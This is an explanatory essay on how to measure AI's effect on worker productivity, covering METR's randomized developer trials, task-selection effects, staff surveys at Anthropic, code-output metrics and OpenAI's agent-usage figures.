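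The 19% also depends on how METR combined the tasks. A study can summarize the effect of AI in at least three ways:

> average of ratios = the plain average of (time with AI ÷ time without AI) over all tasks
>
> geometric mean = the *n*th root of the product of those *n* ratios
>
> ratio of total times = total time with AI ÷ total time without AI

In the earlier example of two tasks with time ratios of 2 and 0.5, the plain average suggested that AI slows work, even though AI cut the total hours almost in half. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 1, which suggests no effect.

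METR's developers did each task only once, so nobody can calculate the average of ratios for the trial. The other two summaries need only the times from each group. For the ratio of total times, an analyst can divide one group's average by the other's. The geometric mean works because the logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, so an analyst can compare the average log time in the two groups. METR did this with a regression:

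> log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(predicted time without AI)

AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The result is e<sup>b</sup> = 1.19, meaning that tasks took 19% more time when AI was allowed. The last term corrects for task difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI were somewhat harder. Developers had predicted that these tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other tasks.

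Lijo reran the analysis on METR's public data, using both summaries with and without that correction.

| Extra time with AI | Corrected for difficulty | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 19% | 23% |
| Ratio of total times | 24% | 34% |

The 34% figure is the least useful, since part of it comes from the harder tasks. The 19% figure is better for questions about a typical task, and the 24% figure for questions about total hours. The 24% figure is larger because times with AI varied more, and a few very long tasks add a lot to a total.

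The 19% slowdown corresponds to a speedup of either 0.84 or 0.81, and the uncertainty in either figure is much larger than the difference between them. Lijo used a method suited to so few developers and got a wider confidence interval, which just includes zero. Lijo estimates that METR's design could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks.

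The data also can't show how often AI helped. Lijo finds them consistent with AI saving time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The average slowdown could be 19% if AI slowed nearly every task a little, or if it sped up most of them and greatly slowed the rest. The difference matters to a developer deciding when to use AI.

### The follow-up

METR started the second trial in August 2025, when developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex that can work on a task for a long time without help. It covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where AI might be expected to help more. METR (2026) published these results in February 2026:

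| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both estimates from the follow-up are speedups, although both intervals include zero. METR calls the first estimate "a speedup of -18%", and the minus sign, which here means faster, is easy to misread. Michels and colleagues write that the follow-up left the original group's estimate essentially unchanged, which would be true only if −18% were a slowdown. Denicola's essay uses negative numbers to mean slower, and gives the first trial's interval as −40% to −2%. Stating the speedup as a factor avoids this confusion.

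Using total hours, Lijo gets a 25% reduction in time for the returning developers instead of 18%, which raises the speedup from 1.22 to 1.33. Switching to total hours had the opposite effect in the first trial, where it made AI look worse.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR calls its follow-up data only very weak evidence for the size of the change, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers refused to take part than before because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. One developer compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

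Developers who did take part could still hold back tasks, and 30–50% told METR they had done so because they didn't want to risk having to do those tasks without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving out a single task like that can change the measured speedup a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All eleven take 40 hours by hand and 21 with AI, a speedup of 1.9. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured speedup is 1.05. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the developer withholds the task before it can be assigned.

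Some developers also didn't finish tasks they had submitted when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those. If they gave up mostly on long tasks, the remaining work without AI would look too quick, which would understate the speedup further. The first trial doesn't seem to have had this problem. Developers left about as many tasks unfinished without AI (seven) as with it (six), and the slowdown was 21% among developers who finished all their tasks. But the first trial may have missed some heavy AI users, and one participant said afterward that they probably wouldn't join another such trial.

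METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup for these developers. Based partly on conversations with them, it thinks AI sped them up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. METR also notes that most developers and tasks don't seem to have been affected, which limits the bias. But it says the missing developers include the most active AI users, who may matter most for forecasts.

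Quality was also less consistent in the follow-up. Some developers told METR that their finished work differed depending on whether they had AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. METR doesn't say which version was better, so it isn't clear whether adjusting for this would raise or lower the estimate.

### How much the effect varied

If AI helps some developers and tasks much more than others, the measured average speedup falls more when those it helps most are missing from the trial. TFD (2026) looked for such differences in an independent analysis of the public data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who seemed to gain the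 most saved 25%.

TFD then made a rough guess at the effect of selection. If half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those that gained most in the data, the overall reduction in time would be about 20%, a speedup of 1.25.

That figure is neither a best guess nor an upper limit. TFD deliberately made choices that favored a large speedup, including the one-hour threshold, and didn't calculate confidence intervals. But the missing tasks could be far outside the range of those in the data. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks expected AI to save 90% of the time on them, and analyzing the submitted tasks can't show whether that was right.

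### Which clock to use

When a developer runs several agents at once, a study could get very different results depending on whether it measures elapsed time, the time the developer actively works, or the time the agents run. The choice makes little difference if the developer works on one task at a time.

Suppose a developer gives three agents one task each, and each task would take two hours by hand. The developer spends 10 minutes briefing each agent in turn, each agent runs for an hour, and the developer then reviews each result for 20 minutes. The first briefing starts at minute 0 and the last review ends at minute 130. Between the last briefing and the first review, the developer has 40 minutes free for other work.

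| What the study times | Minutes for the three tasks | Speedup over 360 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time of each task, added together | 300 | 1.2 |
| Agents' running time, added together | 180 | 2.0 |
| Elapsed time from first briefing to last review | 130 | 2.8 |
| Active human time | 90 | 4.0 |

The first row counts the same minutes up to three times because the tasks overlap. For labor speedup, active human time is the right measure if the developer does something useful in the 40 free minutes. If the developer spends them waiting, they count toward the time the work takes with AI, and the speedup is 2.8. Elapsed time also matters to a customer waiting for a bug fix, and running time matters to whoever pays for the computing power.

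METR told the developers in its first trial to record only active time. Someone who worked on a task for two and a half hours spread over a week recorded two and a half hours, leaving out delays such as a three-day wait for a reviewer. Where METR had usable recordings, it checked the reported times against the recordings' length. The slowdown on those tasks was 25% using the recordings and 24% using the reported times. In the follow-up, multitasking made active time harder to record.

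Denicola did one task at a time in the first trial and thinks running agents in parallel is more promising. A trial that gives people one task at a time can't measure any benefit from parallel work.

In a separate study of its own staff, METR (2026) tried to measure active time directly. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven employees in January 2026, divided each day into 10-minute windows, and counted a window as active if the person typed at least one message in it. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents. An AI model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work by hand.

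The resulting speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across seven people. The employee with the highest speedup ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This is a correlation in a small group, but it suggests that trials with one task at a time could miss a large part of the gain.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. They cover only the work people chose to do with AI, including some they wouldn't have done otherwise, and the AI model's estimates of how long the work would take by hand were usually longer than the employees' own. The method can also miss much of the time spent checking, because someone who spends half an hour reading an agent's code without typing adds nothing to the total. It can also overcount time, since a message that takes five seconds to type counts as ten minutes.

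METR suggests letting participants in future trials work on several tasks at once, or giving them tasks big enough to divide among several agents. It is also considering a trial that assigns each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, and researchers could compare everything each developer finished in a month instead of timing each task. But even more developers might refuse to take part, and researchers would again have to decide how much each piece of finished work is worth.

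## Which tasks are counted, and what workers report

AI changes which tasks people choose as well as how long each one takes. A researcher who can get an interactive dashboard in ten minutes may ask for one every week, but would never have spent days building one by hand. The measured speedup is much larger for these dashboards than for the work the researcher did before AI.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a technical note for METR, compare three measures:

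> uplift on old tasks = time the pre-AI tasks take without AI ÷ time the same tasks take with AI
>
> uplift in value = value of a day's work with AI ÷ value of a day's work without AI
>
> uplift on new tasks = time the tasks chosen with AI would take without it ÷ time they take with it

The new tasks are everything a person does once AI is available, including work that doesn't use it. Cunningham and Whitfill prove that, under certain assumptions, uplift in value is at least as large as uplift on old tasks and no larger than uplift on new tasks.

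Uplift on old tasks is the lowest because it leaves out the benefit of switching tasks. A worker could gain that much without switching, so one who does switch must expect to gain at least as much. Uplift on new tasks is the highest because it is calculated as if someone without AI would do all the new tasks, however long they took. In reality, that person would choose tasks better suited to working without AI.

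The same result holds for the cost of living, with money in place of time. When beef gets more expensive, people buy more chicken, so the price of last year's shopping basket rises by more than their true cost of living. The price of this year's basket rises by less. The economist Konüs showed in 1924 that the true change lies between the two.

### Documents and pull requests

METR illustrates the result with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Each document or pull request takes an hour to write, and the engineer writes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, but now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

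With AI, the old workload would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new workload takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 50%. For the uplift in value, METR assumes that a day's work is worth the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which makes an even split of time the best choice. The value then rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 41%.

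In a stronger example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer's daily output rises from four documents and 0.8 pull requests to four of each.

| Measure | Pull requests 2 times faster | Pull requests 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

In the second case, a study would find a speedup of 1.7 if it timed the old tasks and 3 if it timed the new ones, even though the engineer and the AI are the same.

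The uplift in value depends on how well extra pull requests make up for fewer documents, which is the elasticity of substitution. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, works out the gain when AI makes a task that takes up 10% of someone's time five times faster:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the task took 10% of the time before AI | Gain if it takes 10% of the time now |
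|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

At an elasticity of 2, people shift time toward the tasks AI speeds up. If a task took 10% of their time before AI, it grows to 36% and they gain a lot, but if it takes 10% now, it took only about 2% before and they gain little. We therefore can't determine how much AI helps people from survey data on only how much of their time they currently spend on AI-assisted work.

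Task choice also matters in METR's developer trials. In the first trial, developers didn't seem to change what they worked on because of AI, so time saved and value gained were probably close. By the second, many developers used AI every day, and the tasks they submitted plausibly included both work they would have done without AI and work they took on because of it.

### When the order can reverse

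The proof assumes that people choose tasks to get the most value from their time, and that they know how much AI speeds up each one. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

People can be wrong about where AI helps. Suppose, in a variant of METR's example, that AI halves the time for documents and doesn't speed up pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite. The engineer finishes seven pull requests in seven hours and two documents in one hour. Uplift on old tasks is still 33%, but uplift on new tasks is only 12.5%, because the nine new tasks took eight hours and would have taken nine by hand. By METR's square-root rule, the day's work is worth 6% less than before AI. Mistakes like this are plausible, given how badly the developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI helped them.

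METR lists other reasons the order may not hold. Someone may spend time on a tool that doesn't help yet in order to learn it for later. Employees may not be trying to maximize the value of their work. There is also no standard way to divide a week's work into tasks, and different divisions can give different figures.

### Cadillac tasks

A Cadillac task is one that a person does only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would have taken by hand. The name comes from Cunningham's comparison of AI to a sale in which a Cadillac costs the same as a Toyota. Someone who would otherwise have bought the Toyota gets a better car, but they don't gain the full difference between the usual prices because they were never willing to pay it.

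The same reasoning limits one way of adjusting for quality, which is to count the time needed to match that quality by hand. For the hypothetical report in the first section, that time was 900 minutes, which gave a speedup of 3.1. But if a 600-minute report was good enough and nobody would have paid for the better one, 3.1 is an uplift on new tasks. The uplift in value is between 2.1 and 3.1.

Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building apps for personal use when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, but the gain in value was modest. Earlier tools had already made such apps much easier to build, and the apps still hadn't seemed worth the effort.

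Uplift on new tasks can be much larger than the speedup in value. In a hypothetical week, someone spends one hour directing an agent that builds a program, which would have taken 160 hours by hand, and does 39 hours of other work without AI. Uplift on new tasks is (39 + 160) ÷ 40, or about 5. The program was presumably worth at least an hour of other work, since the person chose to spend an hour on it, but less than 160 hours, since they had never built it by hand. The speedup in value could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 5. If the person could have built the program in ten hours with an earlier tool but chose not to, it was worth less than ten hours and the speedup is at most about 1.2.

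Cadillac tasks matter more as agents take on longer projects. METR notes that agents can now complete some software projects that would take people days or weeks. If the agent in the example built a program that would have taken a person 320 hours, still with one hour of direction, uplift on new tasks would rise to 9, even if the larger program was no more useful than the smaller one.

Some work that people take on only because AI has made it faster is valuable, however. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic told METR that staff used to leave some experiments undone because coding up a single idea took a day or two, and that with AI they now test many more ideas. These extra experiments may be what a research team needs, provided the ideas it used to skip are nearly as good as those it tested. A personal app and an extra experiment can count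 as the same number of hours saved but differ greatly in value.

Cunningham and Whitfill think Cadillac tasks may partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

### An estimate from Claude conversations

The choice of tasks also affects estimates for the whole economy. In *Estimating AI Productivity Gains from Claude Conversations* (2025), Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic concluded that the Claude chatbot could raise productivity by about 17%. They matched conversations to tasks in O*NET, the U.S. government's list of what people do at work, and had a language model estimate how long each would take with and without Claude.

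As METR reconstructs the calculation, people regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%, a speedup of 5. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the gain is approximately the share of work multiplied by the logarithm of the speedup:

> 0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 17%

Economists call this approximation Hulten's theorem. It is exact only for small changes, and a fivefold speedup is large, so the result depends on the assumed elasticity. Cunningham's formula would give about 10% at an elasticity of 0 and 44% at an elasticity of 2 with the same inputs.

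The 17% could be too low because O*NET describes the old mix of tasks. If people shift their time toward work that Claude speeds up, they gain more than a calculation based on the old mix would indicate.

METR thinks the estimate is more likely too high. An O*NET task is really a group of tasks, such as preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents." A fivefold speedup on the memos that people give to Claude doesn't mean a fivefold speedup on the whole group.

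Suppose an office worker used to spend three and a half hours a week on important memos and half an hour on routine ones. Claude makes the routine memos five times faster to write and does nothing for the important ones. The worker now spends three hours on important memos and one hour on routine ones, producing routine memos that would have taken five hours without Claude. The conversations show a speedup of 5, and memos still take four hours a week, so the calculation counts all four hours as five times more productive. But the original memos would now take 3.6 hours instead of four, an uplift of only 1.1.

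METR points out that with enough switching of this kind, any speedup in the conversations is compatible with almost no gain in value. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that people are also more likely to ask Claude for help with tasks where it saves the most time.

### Asking workers about value

Conversation logs can't show what the work was worth, but workers can report it in a survey. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about this between February and April 2026. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers.

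One question was about speed: how much longer their tasks would take without AI. The median answer was 3 times. Three others were about value, meaning whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable:

- How many months would the respondent have needed, without AI, to deliver "equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month"?
- How many copies of the respondent, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, would the team have to hire as a replacement?
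- What fraction of the value would the respondent have produced without AI?

The medians for these three ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the value answers to be lower, because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. For example, an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website 30 times faster has an uplift on new tasks of 3.9 from that alone. The gap may be smaller than expected because some people thought about speed when asked about value, which METR says is common.

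The answers to the value questions were only partly consistent. The months question and the fraction question should give matching results, since someone who would have needed two months would have produced half the value in one. METR found a meaningful discrepancy. It also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because several people can't split a job perfectly, but the answers didn't clearly show this. METR removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for giving many suspect answers, and only about a third of respondents gave no suspect answers.

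Respondents put the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial mistakenly believed they had, so it plausibly reflects what people thought at the time.

METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group. They may have corrected their answers for the trial's finding that people overestimate AI's help, or they may have overcorrected. Their work may also differ from other groups' work, or offer fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation, which would mean the other groups' answers are too high.

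METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions:

| What METR concluded | People |
|---|---|
| Public work shows that the person overstated the gain in value | 2 |
| Description of what the AI did seems doubtful | 2 |
| Agents do an impressive amount of work, but the gain is probably in speed or quantity | 1 |
| Too little information to judge | 2 |

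These checks are informal, but none of the seven cases clearly supports a tenfold gain in value.

METR also tried to check the answers against what respondents would pay for AI tools. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep the tools for that month. This fits with AI being quite useful, but METR considers it weak evidence. An AI model estimated the salaries, and an employee's willingness to pay leaves out what the employer gains.

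The sample wasn't representative either. METR recruited partly through its staff's networks, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Those who finished a long survey about AI may have had unusual views on it.

### Self-reports at Anthropic

Anthropic's employees have reported much larger gains over the course of 2026, but the polls differed in who answered and what they estimated.

| 2026 | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
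|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Fewer than 20 staff | Productivity gain with Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2 |
| March | 130 staff | Increase in output with Mythos Preview | Median of 4 |
| October | Staff voting with emoji in Slack, a workplace chat service | How much faster they did their own work with the best internal model | Average of about 12 |

The small early surveys focused on heavy users. A discussion quoted by the forum user wunan gives a median of 2 and a mean above 3 for one of these surveys, so a few people reported very large gains. A few large answers could also have raised the October average. For example, if nine people report 5 and one reports 75, the average is 12.

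According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat lower than the March figure of 4 and cites METR's research. The figure of 12 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls behind that figure as very loose evidence.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes the March poll for not making clear what the 4 means. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, distinguishes several possibilities:

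- **Serial labor acceleration:** AI is as useful as having everyone do everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings, but without AI.
- **Parallel labor acceleration:** AI is as useful as having four times as many similar employees, but without AI.
- **Current work acceleration:** last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

Working four times faster is worth considerably more than having four times the staff, because people have to coordinate and can't divide every job. METR's question about copies is about parallel speedup (more staff), and its question about months is closer to serial speedup (faster work). Current work acceleration is the uplift on new tasks, so it counts Cadillac tasks at the full time they would take by hand. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys are thinking of current work acceleration.

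In April, Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that serial acceleration was about 1.55 for Anthropic as a whole and 1.75 for research engineering. It thought well-informed employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the serial figure were 4, Redwood's estimate of the time until AI matches human AI researchers would fall from five years to two and a half.

METR's survey gives a rough idea of how much lower the October figure might be if the question had been about value. Respondents' median speed gain of 3 went with value gains of 1.4 to 2. In the same proportion, a speed gain of 12 would go with a value gain of 5.6 to 8. That gain would still be very large, but nobody knows whether the proportion holds for people with much stronger models. If their agents complete longer projects, Cadillac tasks could widen the gap between speed and value.

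### The staff survey in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has also used a staff survey to argue that its AI was not capable enough to be dangerous. Its February 2026 risk report concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence on the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, rather than how much AI sped up the employees' own work.

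METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds this evidence inadequate. The answer that implied the least risk was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." All 16 people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is too high for the risk to be considered very low.

Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up with the people whose answers implied low risk. One of the five never answered the question directly, but METR notes in its original review that Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no.

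The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was a main input in deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see." METR doubts that people can judge a model's capabilities accurately, especially when they have spent little time with the model and must estimate what it could do with better software.

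These problems would tend to make AI look less capable, but asking about speed tends to make it look more helpful, so an analyst can't correct every staff survey by lowering the result.

METR also objects to the reasoning that followed from the survey. Respondents could confidently answer "no" to the replacement question even if AI greatly sped up research, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people decide what to study.

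METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. METR again found catastrophic risk low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was published in November and based on extensive private data. But METR thought it plausible that the company's later models, as of July 15, had already crossed its early warning threshold.

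### The case for asking anyway

Despite these problems, Redwood considers careful surveys of AI companies' staff one of the best available ways to estimate the speedup, particularly for models that aren't public, which outsiders can't use in a trial. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the poll was nearly the only direct public evidence of how much the model helped the company's researchers. Surveys can also reach the heavy users who were missing from METR's second trial.

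Other evidence suggests that the gains are real. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This supports the workers' reports that AI speeds them up, but it doesn't show by how much, since the additional output can include Cadillac tasks. Cotra uses the growth in model capabilities to estimate a labor speedup of roughly 10, close to the staff's figure of 12, but the calculation is very uncertain and the two figures may not measure the same thing.

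Redwood and METR both suggest being more selective about whom to ask. Redwood would rather hear from employees who understand the different definitions of uplift than from a random sample. METR recommends asking managers and people who study productivity how much more value their colleagues produce, since these respondents may be less biased than people judging their own work.

METR also proposes a stronger test, in which respondents state how much money they would want in exchange for giving up AI for a month, and some of them then have to give it up. People would have reason to answer carefully, and researchers could see how respondents' work changed without AI. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether those who predicted a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027 report one then.

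## Counting code and agent activity inside AI companies

An AI company can also count what its staff produce, without asking them how much AI helps. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its average contributor merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The labor speedup was probably well below 8, because coding is only part of research and a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR estimates from this figure that the speedup was about 2.5.

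### From eight times the code to a speedup

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, which was roughly the median answer when Kwa asked people. The simplest version of the model combines code with everything else a researcher does:

> research output = code<sup>β</sup> × other work<sup>1−β</sup>

Here β is the share of time that went to code before AI. When β is one half, this is the same square-root rule that METR used for the engineer who writes documents and pull requests. If AI helps only with code, the amount of other work stays the same, and a rise in code by a factor of M gives:

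> labor speedup = M<sup>β</sup> = 8<sup>0.5</sup> = 2.83

The speedup depends a lot on β, the share of researchers' time that code took before AI. It is 2 if that share was a third and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa is quite unsure of the true share and uses one half throughout for simplicity.

This version also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. For any other elasticity σ, Kwa uses two equations, where U is the labor speedup and g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding:

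> U = [β × g<sup>σ−1</sup> + (1 − β)]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>
>
> M = g<sup>σ</sup> ÷ U<sup>σ−1</sup>

M is known to be 8, so for each elasticity the equations give one value of g and one of U.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labor speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
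| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The labor speedup barely changes with the elasticity because two effects nearly cancel. At a high elasticity, extra code substitutes well for other work, so researchers move time into coding. Part of the eightfold rise in code then comes from extra hours, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding by a factor of less than 8. At a low elasticity, researchers move time out of coding to deal with other bottlenecks, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding by a factor of much more than 8, but the extra code is worth less.

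It is a coincidence that the effects cancel at 8. Near an elasticity of 1, Kwa's approximation is:

> change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, which makes M about 7.4. Away from that value, the estimated speedup depends more on the elasticity. If code had risen threefold, the equations would give a speedup of 1.9 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.6 at an elasticity of 2. If it had risen thirtyfold, the speedups at those elasticities would be 3.5 and 8.5. If code output keeps growing, this method will need a much better estimate of the elasticity than anyone has now.

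Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to rule out low elasticities. Under Amdahl's law, where the elasticity is zero, faster coding could at most double code output, because researchers would put all the time they saved into other work. At an elasticity of 0.3, they would now spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds that share implausibly low and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. This conclusion assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is the best use of their time. If they write it for other reasons, code output could rise eightfold at any elasticity.

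### Adjusting the code for quality

The model so far treats every line of code as equally useful and AI as equally helpful with all of it. Kwa thinks that AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more and that such code tends to be worth less per line. A second version of the model splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts that are hard to substitute for each other. It sets the speedup on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if AI makes low-stakes coding 8 times faster, it makes high-stakes coding twice as fast. If low-stakes code took up between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, the estimated labor speedup falls from 2.83 to between 2.33 and 2.66.

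AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first developer trial, ten developers completed some tasks with AI allowed and some without. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI (95% confidence interval). Kwa calls the central estimate of 1.83 sketchy. Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and the version with two kinds of code then gives a speedup of 1.84 to 2.08.

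The 1.83 figure comes from early 2025, and current models could be more or less verbose. Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates Anthropic's figure by much more than a factor of two, because most of the increase came after AI was already writing most of the code, and Kwa's impression is that later models aren't much wordier. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Even if all of the initial increase was padding, code still grew by a factor of 3.2 after that, which gives a speedup of 1.8 in the simple model. However, researchers who produce this much code may no longer have time to read it, in which case nobody trims it.

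Some of the new code does new things that hardly matter. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for viewing long agent runs and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. These are the Cadillac tasks of the previous section. Suppose half of Anthropic's code is of this kind and is worth a tenth as much as normal code. The eightfold rise is then equivalent to a 4.4-fold rise (4 + 0.4), the same as after the verbosity adjustment, and the simple model gives a speedup of 2.1. Applying both adjustments lowers the speedup to 1.55.

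Discounting for low-value code could count the same effect twice. In the model, each extra line is already worth less than the one before, which is why eight times the code gives much less than eight times the research. A further discount makes sense only if researchers write more low-value code than the model predicts. Kwa also argues that this code should be worth at least 4% as much as normal code that takes equally long to write by hand, because people at METR mostly get less than a 25-fold speedup on it and still choose to spend time on it.

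That floor, like the rest of the model, assumes that researchers divide their time well. They may instead code more than they should because it has become fun or because their employer encourages it. Suppose the best split is still half and half, but researchers now spend 80% of their time on code. An eightfold rise in code then means that each hour of coding is only five times as productive as before, while other work has fallen to 40% of its old level. The speedup is the square root of 8 × 0.4, or 1.8, compared with 2.2 if they had kept the even split. Kwa expects this problem to get worse as AI gets faster, whereas verbosity is closer to a constant factor.

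Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code in the past twelve months as a contributor, so the average per contributor would rise if occasional coders stopped coding, even if nobody else wrote more. New coders from other departments would lower it. Kwa considers a large distortion unlikely.

### Help outside coding, and a disagreement

All of these estimates assume that AI helps only with code. If it also makes other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple model's 2.83 rises to 3.22. This would cancel less than half of the verbosity adjustment, but a speedup of 1.83 on other work would cancel all of it. The eightfold figure is also an average over a quarter when code output was growing quickly. Kwa roughly extrapolates it to above 10 by the end of June, which would give at least 3.2 in the simple model.

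| Assumptions | Labor speedup |
|---|---|
| Eight times as much code, all equally useful | 2.83 |
| AI helps less with high-stakes code | 2.33–2.66 |
| The same, with code 1.83 times as long | 1.84–2.08 |
| All code equally useful, other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.22 |

Kwa thinks that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers a speedup of more than 2, but colleagues at METR disagree. One colleague, Nate Rush, finds a speedup of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as long, and about half of what remains after adjusting for length has very little value, there is only around 2.5 times as much useful code. Under the simple model, that corresponds to a speedup of 1.6. Rush also thinks Kwa gives too little weight to whose code Anthropic is counting.

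Anthropic could settle part of this. A sample of its old and new code would show how verbose the new code is, and records of how researchers spend their time would narrow down the elasticity. Without such data, 2.5 is a reasonable guess for mid-2026, but the adjustments are large enough to put the true figure below 2. (Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling its overall progress doesn't contradict Kwa, because progress also depends on computing power. By November, Cotra thought Anthropic had already passed that point.)

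### Agent activity at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports counts of how much the company's researchers use agents, and a November follow-up with the same title updates many of the figures. Some of the numbers are far larger than any plausible speedup. For example, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median researcher's agents generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

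| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 per human workday (August) | 5.7 per researcher per day (November report) |
| Median daily agent use per researcher, at list prices | Over $600 (August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Delegated tasks of 2–4 hours completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Delegated tasks of 4–8 hours completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

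An agent workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether or not it produces anything useful. If each one replaced a full day of a person's work and took no time to supervise, 5.7 agent workdays would give a labor speedup of 6.7. If each replaced a fifth of a day, the speedup would be 2.1. Running time could also understate the agents' contribution, because models can work much faster than people, as they did on GDPval. Faster chips would reduce the number of agent workdays without reducing the work done.

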